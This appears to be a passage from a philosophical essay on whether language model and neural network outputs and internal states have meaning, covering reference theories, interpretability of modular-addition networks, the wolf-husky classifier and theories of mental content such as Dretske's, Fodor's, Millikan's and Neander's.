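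They don't claim that this proves the model's word refers, because the model may also have to belong to the community. But they argue that isolation from the world needn't prevent this. Suppose Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for sending and receiving text. If he learned to write ordinary messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The example is a good reply to someone who thinks reference requires perception, but it is less persuasive against someone who thinks reference requires intentions, since most people would assume Izzy has those.

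Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history can't explain its reference by itself. An explanation of why one thing happened and not another has to cite a difference between the two cases. If John developed paresis, a late result of syphilis, and José didn't, the explanation may be that only John had untreated syphilis. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to the liquid on Putnam's imaginary planet, because nobody on Earth has encountered that liquid. But the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because there was oxygen wherever there was water. Appealing to chemists doesn't help much, since they too use "water" differently in different tasks.

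This is a serious problem for a theory of how "water" got its meaning, but less clearly one for language models, which arrived long after people had settled that "water" isn't a word for oxygen. The word might keep its established meaning in a model's output even if the model never repeats whatever settled it.

Ostertag also relies on Kripke's requirement that anyone who picks up a name intend to keep its reference. In Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark fails this requirement, but the owner breaks the chain of reference by intending something new. If a word keeps its old reference unless somebody gives it a new one, a model without intentions couldn't break the chain. This view departs from what Kripke wrote, but it fits his example.

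Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different problem, about names that many people share. If most uses of "Muhammad" in the training text refer to a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score would apparently be talking about the boxer, which would be absurd. However, the name in this conversation presumably comes from the customer's own file or message, so the chain that determines whom it refers to can start there and not in the training text.

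In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) accept that the externalist argument applies to a narrow class of words, such as proper names. The argument is harder to apply to "democracy", which doesn't trace back to any particular object, or to "here", since it is unclear where a model is. They then reject the externalist idea of reference altogether. On their internalist view, words are instructions to systems in the mind, and it is people who refer, by using words with certain intentions.

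They also imagine a model that writes as fluently as an ordinary one but was trained only on ant tracks that accidentally spelled out English sentences. They suggest that surely nothing interesting would follow about reference. But an externalist can agree, on the grounds that the tracks have the wrong history.

If Baggio and Murphy are right, the word "Peano" doesn't refer to anything, whether Luke or the chatbot uses it. On their view, Luke himself refers to Peano and the chatbot doesn't, so the dispute is again about intentions. They accept that people still need to check a machine-written biography of Peano for errors, which is awkward for their view if the text isn't about him.

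Grindrod reaches a conclusion close to Mandelkern and Linzen's by a different argument. Grindrod thinks writers should assess language models using theories of how words get their content, rather than theories of how mental states get theirs, as many do. New users of a word can rely on a language that already exists, so a system could use words meaningfully without having a mind. Grindrod supports this with Evans's account of naming and Ruth Millikan's teleosemantics, in which meaning depends on function.

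Even people who accept such a view may want to know more. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that a history may explain how a model's words connect with earlier human uses, but does not fully describe their reference.

### What the reader supplies

People learn a lot from the outputs of language models, which is surprising if those outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers that a bat can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false.

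A reader can interpret any readable string a model produces, whatever else is true of the model. But a reader can interpret the ant's track too, so readers' interpretations are a poor explanation of what a string means. Lederman and Mahowald raise this difficulty for Cappelen and Dever, whose theory gives weight to what interpreters can learn. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about Sita, her listeners' interpretation didn't make what she said true.

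Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that there is no fact about which kind of bat the model's sentence concerns. But their view also implies that if the chatbot invents a missed payment, Lucie can't strictly say that what it wrote was false, only that her interpretation of it was. This is hard to accept if a causal chain can explain how the sentence got its meaning.

### Names that a model makes up

A causal chain of past uses is less help in explaining what a newly invented word means. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give facts about them. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" had a role in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was arrested and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before.

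They also propose a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names parts of it and then describes it using those names. They don't report results for it, but they consider what would follow if models passed.

Lederman and Mahowald look for a person whose intentions could give such a name its reference, and one possibility is the model's makers. Someone who builds a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of, and the makers of a model might similarly intend its future words to refer. But then the same model would produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot, but not if another built it to measure the probability of sentences.

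The user seems a better candidate, since the user asked for a name that would refer to somebody. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a program that picks words at random had happened to produce the prompt. This fits badly with their view that such a program doesn't produce sentences. On that view, the random prompt wouldn't be a request, and it is less obvious that the name given in response would refer to anyone.

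Their preferred explanation is that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre, which interpretationists would count as evidence that it has intentions. But there may be a simpler explanation. Astronomers could name Neptune by describing it, and the text around "Marion Starlight" describes someone very like Robespierre. If the words in that description have inherited their meanings, they may determine who the name stands for, while the user's request makes it a name. Grindrod's use of Evans suggests a similar division of roles, in which models can use existing names but can't act as producers of a naming practice.

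### Whether anybody asserts it

The chatbot's sentence could be in English and about Lucie without being an assertion. Someone who asserts something vouches for it, and others can hold her to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if models don't assert anything, their outputs aren't testimony, so people can't learn from them the way they learn from a witness.

Anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer whose brief cited a case that didn't exist. The citation looked like a claim about a real case, and people could look for the case and find none. But the lawyer was answerable for the citation because she practised law and had submitted it to a court, whereas a model has no such position to lose. Lucie can likewise hold the bank to what its chatbot tells her, and if anyone has asserted that she missed a payment, it is probably the bank.

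### Contents that no human language expresses

We have assumed so far that if the chatbot's sentences mean anything, they mean what they would mean in English. Cappelen and Dever (2024) question this in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*.

Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical, weather, traffic and other records, and picks out a factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. If the factor doesn't match any disease or other cause that people have a word for, the system's output would have what Cappelen and Dever call alien content.

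They suggest that people could still partly understand it by finding a human concept that does a similar job, or by introducing a new word, such as "gloobish". If "gloobish" only means "whatever the system picks out", it doesn't tell anyone much. The word would be more useful if it came to express the same property as the output, but for that people would need to know what connects the output with the property.

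That connection might be alien too. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was trained on text from the web archive Common Crawl. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" may depend on how the archive extracts and stores text from websites.

Cappelen and Dever recognise that if AI systems can have their own way of meaning things, someone might claim that rocks do too, and that a pet rock is saying it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals are. They reply that whatever determines content has to be able to explain what contents do. If contents are truth conditions, for example, the position of the crystals would have to explain why the rock's "statement" is true in some situations and false in others, and it can't. If an AI system's contents are too strange to have truth conditions, they would ask what purpose those contents serve. For a system that guides the economy,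 the contents might be whatever makes sense of judging how well it does that.

The lifespan example does well by this standard because the system responds differently to things that have the factor and things that don't, so there is something for its output to be right or wrong about. It is also not very strange for a new discovery to need a new word. The Common Crawl example does worse because the archive would store the sentence "snow is white" in the same way if snow were green. It is therefore hard to see how the archive's methods could give the sentence truth conditions, whether familiar or alien.

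Cappelen and Dever offer this example only as a possibility, and nothing rules out alien content in a language model. But their earlier principle of maximising interpreters' knowledge favours the ordinary reading, because people already learn a lot by reading chatbots' sentences as English, and nobody has yet proposed an alien reading from which they could learn more.

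## Ways to explain an output: calculation or contentful reasons

Lucie's 550 can mean something even if nothing that led to it did, as with the lottery machine that lights up the word "winner". To find out whether her score is like that, we need to separate four explanations that the bank could give her:

1. *The forward calculation.* SmartCredit multiplied and added the numbers in her file, using its weights, and the last layer came to 550.
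2. *Training.* The designers' procedure adjusted the weights until the outputs for old cases came close to the assessors' scores.
3. *The input.* Some of the facts in her file, such as her late payments, made a difference to the score.
4. *Internal states.* Something in the middle of the network represented, say, that she pays late, and it lowered the score because it represented that.

The calculation explains the exact number. Anyone with the file, the weights and enough time can work out the 550 without knowing what a loan is. Training explains why SmartCredit has weights that give useful scores. But the training was the same for every applicant, so it can't by itself explain why Lucie got 550 and her neighbour got 700.

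To find out which facts in the file mattered, the bank can change an entry and run the network again. Suppose the score rises to 640 without the late payments. Then they made a difference, and Lucie knows what to avoid. This gets harder when facts overlap. Suppose the network gives 550 to anyone with late payments or a low income, and Lucie has both. Changing only one of them leaves her score where it was, though changing both would raise it.

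None of this requires the network to have a state that is about late payments. A table listing a score for every possible file could give the same score as SmartCredit for each one. The same facts would then make the same differences, but the only step between the file and the score would be finding the right row. An explanation by internal states therefore makes a further claim about how the network gets from the facts to the score.

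All four explanations can be true together. When a doctor prescribes penicillin, neurons fire in her brain, medical school has shaped how they fire, her decision depends on the patient's throat swab, and she believes that the patient has a bacterial infection. Nobody concludes from the neurons that she has no beliefs. The explanations conflict only if someone also claims that one of them leaves nothing for another to explain. The bank makes this claim when it tells Lucie that there was a calculation and nothing more.

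### What "irreducibly complicated" could mean

Cappelen and Dever contrast contentful reasons with "irreducibly complicated mathematical computations". Someone who describes SmartCredit this way could be making any of three claims.

One is that no description of the computation is shorter than the computation itself. This is possible, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so at least one string of every length has no shorter description. But it is very hard to prove this about a particular string. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed, consistent set of axioms can prove it for only finitely many strings. Someone who has looked for a shorter description of SmartCredit and failed has some evidence that there isn't one, but no proof. They would also need to say what they were trying to describe. If training started from truly random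 numbers, the exact weights may keep traces of those numbers that have no shorter description, even though a short rule predicts nearly all the scores.

A weaker claim is that a shorter description exists but no human could understand it. To establish this, someone would have to produce the description, perhaps with a computer's help, check that it predicts the outputs, and show that people can't follow it even with good notation and plenty of time. The result would hold only for the tools people had tried.

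The remaining claim is that people could understand a shorter description that wouldn't need to say what any internal state is about. Producing a description without content isn't enough to establish this, because arithmetic already describes every network without mentioning content, just as physics does for every person. The claim has to be that adding content to the short description would explain nothing more.

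The size of a network doesn't establish any of the three. A network with a billion weights, all set to zero, has a one-line description, while a short table of random digits may have no description shorter than itself. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, as Cappelen and Dever point out, is also a black box to anyone who looks inside, yet we don't conclude that people never act for reasons. Their philosopher gets Alfred, the sceptical developer, to consider that talk of content may be as hard to do without for AI systems as it is for people. Alfred could still resist this, since each of us seems to know from our own case that people have thoughts, but he can't base his scepticism on the number of neurons.

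### A network that adds

In the same dialogue, Alfred bets that he could build a pocket calculator out of a neural network. Researchers have since studied something close to this, a network that adds whole numbers *modulo* 113, which means that it starts again from 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to do addition. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answers for those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Nobody had programmed a method of addition into it, so the researchers examined its weights to find out how it got the answers.

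They found that the network places each number on a circle. If *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, and the network stores its two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It does the same for *b*. It then combines them in a way that matches two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

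These are the coordinates of the sum. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer *c* from 0 to 112, using a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

A cosine is never greater than 1, and this one reaches 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, which happens only for the right answer.

One circle would be enough if the network calculated with perfect precision, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined in most detail uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. The table shows the scores of three candidate answers to 100 + 30, with the circles weighted equally, although the network gives some more weight than others.

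| *k* | Candidate 17 | Candidate 18 | Candidate 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

On the first circle alone, 25 is almost tied with the right answer. The second circle separates them.

The formula might fit by coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by changing the network. The network did much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from the scores, but its error fell by 70% when they removed everything else. They also found ten directions in the middle layer's activations, two for each circle, that corresponded to the cosine and sine of the sum. Without those directions, the network did worse than if it had treated all 113 answers as equally likely.

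This network has more than 200,000 weights, more than SmartCredit has, yet a few lines of trigonometry account for 95% of the variation in its scores. So it can be reduced to a shorter description that people can understand.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this work described what goes into the middle layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. They explained that step for a related kind of network. Each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds the rectangles together to approximate the area, which is the cosine that the network needs. With this explanation, they could put a limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers. This is a good test of whether somebody has found a shorter description, because a list of the layer's outputs wouldn't save any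 work. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied a similar test to 151 small transformers, and found that proofs about a network's performance tended to be shorter when they relied on more understanding of how it works.

The same network also shows that one of the four explanations can change while another stays the same. Early in training, it memorised the pairs it was trained on. Nanda and colleagues found that, between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds of training, removing the five frequencies hurt its performance on those pairs more and more, while its performance with the frequencies left in hardly changed. So the internal explanation of a correct answer was changing, while the answer stayed the same and depended on the same two numbers throughout.

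Other questions about the network can be answered only by looking at its training. For instance, nothing about addition favours frequency 14 over 15. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using. The shortest exact description of all the weights may be the training program together with its seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting weights. That description might fit on a page or two, but it would tell us almost nothing about how the network adds, so a short description isn't necessarily a good explanation.

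### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks may not all add in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and argued that some use a different procedure, which they call the Pizza. They call the one described above the Clock.

In the Pizza procedure, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 is towards 3, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 10 is towards 9, on the other side of the centre but on the same line through it. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so the network can find the answer from the line. But 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which is on every such line, even though their sums are different.

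With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. When Zhong and colleagues left a supposed Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. A supposed Clock network had no such trouble with particular distances.

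In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more general method rather than separate procedures. In this method, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the groups. The table above shows roughly how this works. On their view, the Clock and the Pizza differ only in the way two programs would if they searched in the same order but stored their data differently.

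In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They found that for a given circle, the inputs to the middle layer formed nearly the same flat disc in both networks. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), by contrast, reports networks adding modulo 31 whose final scores fit the Clock's formula, and adding the Pizza's formula barely improves the fit. But Yip and colleagues found that a network can use the Pizza procedure and still produce scores like a Clock's, because extra frequencies compensate for the pairs that are nearly opposite. So the scores alone may not reliably show which procedure a network uses.

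Researchers haven't yet settled which procedure these networks use, and the answer may depend on how detailed a description we want. But all these descriptions are far shorter than a list of weights, and all place the numbers on circles.

A computation can also look irreducible because people have described it in the wrong terms. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested that their method was less intelligible than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had put the numbers in an unsuitable order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, we can add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Arranging the numbers by power showed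 that the network was again using a few circles and adding the exponents.

All this concerns small networks with one simple task, and Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that others have found similar patterns in large language models doing arithmetic. That doesn't show that SmartCredit has a short description, since creditworthiness may not have any structure as simple as a circle.

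### Whether the circles are about numbers

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the adding network as representing numbers as rotations. If this description is literally true, some of the network's internal states have content, and it outputs 17 partly because one state represents 100 and another represents 30.

The trigonometry doesn't prove this, because it shows how the activations depend on which symbols went in, and we are the ones who read the symbols as numbers. Other readings fit equally well. Suppose we read each symbol as twice its usual number, modulo 113. Then "100" stands for 87, "30" for 60 and "17" for 34. The network's answer is still correct, since 87 + 60 is 147, which is 34 modulo 113. The same is true for every other pair of symbols, and for multiplying by any whole number from 1 to 112. That gives 112 numerical readings on which the network adds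 perfectly, and nothing in its procedure favours the usual one. We could also read the symbols as seats at a round table with 113 places, and the sums as moves around it.

The successful reduction therefore doesn't settle whether a short description needs no content. Still, the circles are better candidates for representations than many other states. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three conceptions of representation that scientists and philosophers use. On the most permissive, a state represents whatever it carries information about. On another, the information must be useful to the system or in a form it could easily use. On the most demanding, the system must actually use the state. The circles seem to satisfy all three, since their coordinates depend on the input, later parts of the network can read them with simple sums, and the answers go wrong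 without the circles.

A theory of content needs more than information, because information alone doesn't allow for misrepresentation. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering her eyes reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone's do, so the amount of information can't explain her mistake. Whether it is enough to add how the information is used depends on what we want the notion of content for, and philosophers disagree about that.

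### What content adds

William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), thinks scientists often call a state a representation when it does nothing that a representation does. He asks anyone who uses the word to say how the state serves as a representation in the system. Responding reliably to something and causing something else isn't enough, because a gun's firing pin does that too. It moves when someone pulls the trigger, and it sets off the cartridge, but we gain nothing by saying it represents the trigger to the cartridge.

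Suppose the bank finds a unit in SmartCredit whose activation rises with the number of late payments and lowers the score. On Ramsey's view, this unit may be no more than a firing pin. It passes on an effect, and we can fully explain how it does so without saying that it is about late payments.

Ramsey is more willing to count something as a representation if the system uses it the way a traveller uses a map. Distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground, and the traveller relies on that correspondence to find the way. The circles in the adding network come closer to this, because adding 1 corresponds to the same turn wherever we start, and the network relies on that correspondence to get its answers. So the network may pass Ramsey's test where a single unit in SmartCredit would fail it. But the 112 readings are a problem here too, because one structure can serve as a map of many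 different territories, and we would still have to say which of them it represents.

Frances Egan gives content a smaller role in "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014). In her view, a computational theory of vision specifies the mathematical function that some part of the visual system computes. When scientists add that that part's states represent edges, they are giving a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain, such as seeing where one object ends and another begins. The gloss is useful, but it isn't part of the theory proper. In different surroundings, the same mechanism could compute the same function without helping anyone see edges, and scientists would then describe its content differently.

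Egan's view fits the film company whose network ended up with SmartCredit's exact weights by coincidence. The two networks compute the same function, and whether we speak of late payments or late-night viewing depends on where the numbers came from and what the company wants to know. But her view has an odd result for the adding network. She treats mathematical content as part of the theory, so the adding network's states could be about numbers in a way that SmartCredit's states aren't about payments.

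If Egan is right, it may be difficult to give Lucie a contentful reason for her score. Such a reason has to help produce the score because of what it represents. If "late payments" is only our gloss on a state, then the state's mathematical properties produce the score, and what it represents is useful only to us. But the same seems to hold for the doctor's belief, since her neurons don't respond to the word "infection" either. Someone who still thinks she prescribed penicillin because of what she believed must accept that content can explain things without being a further physical cause acting on the neurons.

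In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that correct representations explain why a system succeeds at what it does, and incorrect ones why it fails. For example, a fisherman might earn a steady amount each year, but nearly all of it in summer. His file is accurate, yet a state in SmartCredit that usually goes with unreliable earnings becomes active, his score falls, and the bank turns away a customer who would have repaid. SmartCredit calculated the score as it always does, so we can't tell from the arithmetic that anything went wrong. But if the state represented his earnings as unreliable, we can say what the mistake was and why it led to a bad decision.

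Egan could accept all of this as a useful gloss. She could also say that we can explain the failure without content, because the state usually goes with unreliable earnings and in this case it didn't. We can likewise explain the Pizza network's failures by the geometric fact that the midpoint of two nearly opposite numbers is close to the centre. But to call the resulting answer a *failure*, we already need to take the network to be adding. This suggests that explanations of success and failure need some standard of correctness, though the standard might belong to the output alone. To show that the fisherman's case involves an internal misrepresentation, Shea would have to say what makes the state about reliable earnings.

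### Outputs as evidence only

The outputs themselves might not need content either. Cappelen and Dever say Alfred should have made this objection. He could have said that a network's output is only evidence, as a fever is, and that we can learn from it without treating it as a statement.

One example is a network for self-driving cars. Its designers train it on photographs that people have sorted into those with stop signs and those without. After training, a red light blinks when the camera faces a stop sign. On the evidence-only view, the light is just a reliable detector. We are entitled to form beliefs by relying on it, but the light doesn't mean that there is a stop sign.

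Cappelen and Dever ask what entitles us to call a neural network a detector of stop signs. The network responds to what they call property S, some enormously complicated pattern in the numbers that make up a photograph. People may be unable to grasp S, and human languages may have no way to express it except by giving it a name like "S". Training shows only that most of the photographs with stop signs had S and most of the others didn't. Another network trained on the same photographs might pick up a different property that agrees with S on nearly every case so far. Changes to a photograph that nobody would notice can also make the network get it wrong. They conclude that the match between S and stop signs in training gives us no reason to expect the match to continue.

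That conclusion seems too strong. The designers can test the network on thousands of new photographs, and if it does well, we have some reason to rely on it on similar roads. Photographs of stop signs also have S because of the signs' shape and colour. A stop sign can therefore cause the light to blink by giving the photograph S, though Cappelen and Dever treat the connection between S and the light as a rival to the connection between stop signs and the light. A smoke alarm likewise responds to particles in the air, and we can still rely on it to detect fires.

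They make a better argument when they suggest that a full theory of reliability would come close to being a theory of content. A detector has to be reliable at detecting something in particular. If the light blinks at a red umbrella whose photograph has S, that is an error if the device is a detector of stop signs, but not if it is a detector of S. To count its errors, we have to choose between these descriptions, and whatever justifies our choice will do much of what a theory of content does.

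Someone who holds the evidence-only view can answer that the choice depends on what we want to know. The same blink may be evidence of a stop sign, of a junction ahead and of a working battery, and we can ask how reliable it is for each. The light doesn't have to be really about one of them. This answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to use the detector, but it means giving up the idea that the light can be right or wrong independently of what somebody is using it to find out.

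If the evidence-only view applies to the whole of SmartCredit, the bank could still tell Lucie that a score of 550 is good evidence that someone won't repay, and that her late payments affected her score. But Cappelen and Dever hold that there are no reasons without content, though they admit that this simplifies a large debate. If they are right, then on this view the network never had a reason for her score, and more research on its internal states wouldn't find one.

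## What could fix the content of a state inside a network

Someone who rejects the evidence-only view still has to explain how a state in the middle of a network could be about one thing rather than another. Training anchors the meaning of a classifier's output by scoring it, but nobody scores or labels the intermediate states. Philosophers of mind have worked on a similar problem for decades, because nobody labels the states of a brain either. Their theories give different answers even for a very simple classifier.

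### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

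The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right, to see whether they would notice that it relied on snow. Twelve students suggested that it might be using the snow or the background, and ten trusted it to work in the real world. After seeing which parts of the photographs had counted towards the answers, 25 mentioned the snow and only three still trusted the classifier.

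In the 20 training photographs, snow and wolves always went together, so nothing in them could separate the two. A looser match makes the theories easier to compare. Imagine a larger training set, with these invented figures:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Husky | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Imagine also that one unit in the middle of the network is on exactly when the photograph shows snow, and that the later layers answer "wolf" when it is on and "husky" when it is off. The network then gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right.

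We can measure the unit's information in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Half the photographs show snow, so we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about snow. Looking at the unit removes all of it, so the unit carries 1 bit of information about snow.

Half the photographs show wolves, so we also start with 1 bit of uncertainty about wolves. When the unit is on, the probability of a wolf is 475/500, or 0.95, and the uncertainty that remains is

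−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits.

When the unit is off, the probability of a wolf is 0.05, which leaves the same uncertainty. The unit therefore carries roughly 0.71 bits (1 − 0.286) of information about wolves.

The unit could mean that there is snow or that there is a wolf. If it means that there is snow, the network may have answered "wolf" because there was snow, which is a poor reason but still a reason. If it means that there is a wolf, it is an early version of the answer rather than a reason for it.

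### Meaning as correlation

Perhaps a state is about whatever it reliably occurs with. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on the way smoke carries information about fire. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), he held that a state carries the information that P only if the probability of P is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. When our unit is on, the probability of snow is 1 and the probability of a wolf is 0.95, so on this theory the unit means snow.

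This answer runs into trouble when the network is given new photographs. Suppose ten new photographs show huskies on white sand, and the unit comes on for all ten. It has now been on for 510 photographs, of which only 500 show snow, so the probability of snow when the unit is on has dropped to about 0.98. But all 510 show either snow or white sand. If the unit means whatever it goes with perfectly, it means "snow or white sand", and the ten responses we would naturally call mistakes are correct.

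We also add anything else that turns the unit on, such as an overexposed lawn, to the list. Something on the list is then always present when the unit is on, so the unit can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a related difficulty with causes. A dog reflects light, which forms an image on the retina, which produces a brain state. We can't tell from causation alone whether the state is about the dog, the light or the image. For our unit, the candidates would include the snow, the light reaching the camera and a white patch at the bottom of the picture.

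Dretske proposed that only the correlations during a learning period fix a state's content, so that errors are possible afterwards. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a similar option for networks, on which a state represents what it correlates with under training conditions. This idea suits networks better than people because a network's training has a definite beginning and end. However, no training photograph showed white sand, so during training the unit correlated as perfectly with "snow or white sand" as with snow, and both score 1 bit. Replying that sand played no part in the training relies on what the unit responded to, and not only on the correlations.

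Fodor proposed instead that a thought can be about zebras even if painted mules sometimes cause it, because the mules' link to the thought depends on the zebras' link and not the other way round. Painted mules wouldn't cause the thought if zebras didn't, but zebras would still cause it if nobody ever mistook a painted mule for a zebra.

Fodor's test seems to favour "white patch" over "snow" as the content of our unit. The unit comes on for sand because sand looks like snow, which seems to favour "snow" over "sand". But it comes on for snow only because snow makes a white patch in the photograph. If it stopped responding to white patches, it would stop responding to snow, but it could still respond to white patches if all the snow were muddy.

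### What training kept the unit for

Teleosemantic theories use functions to explain how a state can be wrong. A thing can fail to perform its function and still have it, as when a heart fails to pump. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of these theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. If our unit has the function of coming on for snow, it misrepresents when it comes on for sand, however often that happens.

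Ruth Millikan developed one of the most influential of these theories. Polo Camacho and Symons (2021) point out in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation* that it differs from most other accounts of content by relying on the evolutionary history of living things. A network has no ancestors, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough for the theory to apply. Training keeps the weights that reduce the penalty, much as selection keeps the traits that help animals survive and reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the penalty, because both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

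Another difference is that natural selection works on a population, while training usually changes a single network that has no competitors. Learning in animals is a closer comparison, since it also changes one individual by keeping what works.

We can calculate what training rewarded in the unit. Under the logarithmic rule, this time with logarithms to base 2, a network with no information about the animal gets its lowest average penalty, 1, by always giving "wolf" a probability of 0.5. With the unit, it can give 0.95 when the unit is on and 0.05 when it is off, which lowers the average penalty to 0.286. The reduction, about 0.71, equals the number of bits the unit carries about wolves. The unit's full bit about snow helped only because snow was correlated with wolves. If half the wolves and half the huskies had stood in snow, the unit would still have carried 1 bit about snow, but it wouldn't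 have reduced the penalty at all.

This suggests that the unit's function is to detect wolves. But the unit went with wolves only because it responded to snow, and a full explanation of why training kept it has to mention both. The choice between "snow" and "wolf" changes which photographs the unit gets wrong:

| Photograph | Unit | If it is about snow | If it is about wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | on | right | right |
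| Husky in snow | on | right | wrong |
| Wolf on grass | off | right | wrong |
| Husky on grass | off | right | right |
| Wolf on white sand | on | wrong | right |
| Husky on white sand | on | wrong | wrong |

If the unit is about snow, it is right about all 1,000 training photographs, and the network's mistakes come from a later step that outputs "wolf" in response to snow. If the unit is about wolves, the unit itself is wrong 50 times.

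### Producers and users

Philosophers have debated what fixes the content of a toad's visual states. Some of these states respond to small, dark, moving objects, and the toad snaps at whatever triggers them. Insects usually trigger them, but a moving scrap of cardboard can too.

In Karen Neander's theory, what a state represents depends on what produces it. Toads that responded to small, dark, moving objects caught more flies, so the state's function is to respond to such objects, and it represents them. A toad that snaps at cardboard has seen correctly but is unlucky that the object isn't food. Millikan instead bases content on the systems that use the state. Snapping and swallowing help the toad only if the object is food, so the state represents food and misrepresents the cardboard. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether the corresponding state in frogs is more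 like "frog food" or "small moving objects".

Neander's approach suggests that our unit means snow, because it responds to snow. Millikan's suggests that it means there is a wolf, because the later layers use it to produce the answer "wolf", which is right only if there is a wolf.

The choice would matter to Lucie. If a unit in SmartCredit responds to late payments and lowers the score, she can learn from what activates it that late payments counted against her. Looking at how the later layers use the unit may give her only "bad risk", which she already knew. User-based theories tend to make the content of internal states closer to the verdict, at least in a network with only one task.

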